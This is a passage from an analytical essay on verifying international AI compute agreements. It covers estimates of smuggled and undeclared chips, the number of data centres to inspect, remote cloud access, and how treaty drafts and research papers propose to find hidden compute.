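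*AI 2040: Plan A*, a recent scenario by the AI Futures Project, is much more optimistic. In it, the United States and China jointly control chip production and use customer records to search for existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the scenario's estimate that they could locate 98.5 per cent of these chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, fewer than the 466,000 that smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 alone, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The two governments would therefore have to find at least a third of the smuggled chips even if they found every other chip in the world. This may be possible with China's full cooperation, which the scenario assumes, but not with the evidence outsiders have now.

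### Small objects that people can use from far away

Tankers can use only a few North Korean ports, but data centres can be almost anywhere, and the number of buildings to check rises quickly as the limit on compute falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. These figures cover only buildings already identified as data centres.

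Chips can also be used remotely from other countries, which fuel cannot. A treaty has to say whether a rented chip counts toward the limit of the country where it is located or that of the customer's country. The oil cap left a similar question open about undeclared fuel, and both sides used the ambiguity. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement, and two others would require providers to check who their customers are.

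*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of around 5,000 chips each may be able to carry out a large training run together. A limit on the size of each site would miss this, so inspectors would need a national total, which is harder to estimate.

### What current proposals do about undeclared compute

Most proposals try to avoid estimating hidden chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 United Nations advisory brief, calls computing power one of the most promising points for verification, because governments can control the movement of the hardware or change its design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Inspectors would count the chips where they are installed and use cameras to make sure they stay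 there. The paper adds that most of the methods it describes need years of research before anyone can use them.

Chips sold before a treaty begins are harder to account for. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, using sales records, electricity data, interviews and rewards for owners who come forward. In an appendix, the drafters expect registration of the smallest clusters to take until the second year. They think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They also call it a significant challenge to give one country justified confidence that another has no secret project.

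*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. It proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three rely on features built into chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. That independence would help with capture-recapture, since a whistleblower and a satellite are unlikely to miss a site for the same reason. But the people-based layers, which governments could set up soonest, have what the paper calls "unclear effectiveness". Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

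In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They see limited use in checks that one country carries out alone, because outsiders cannot reliably learn in detail what another country's computers are doing. Such checks can still show broadly how that country is investing in chips and power. The American tanker count was a check of this kind.

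Interest in finding hidden compute may be growing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms in four groups, one of which covers covert projects, although its rankings rest on an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what should happen after someone detects a violation, which were the questions on which the Committee got stuck in the oil case.
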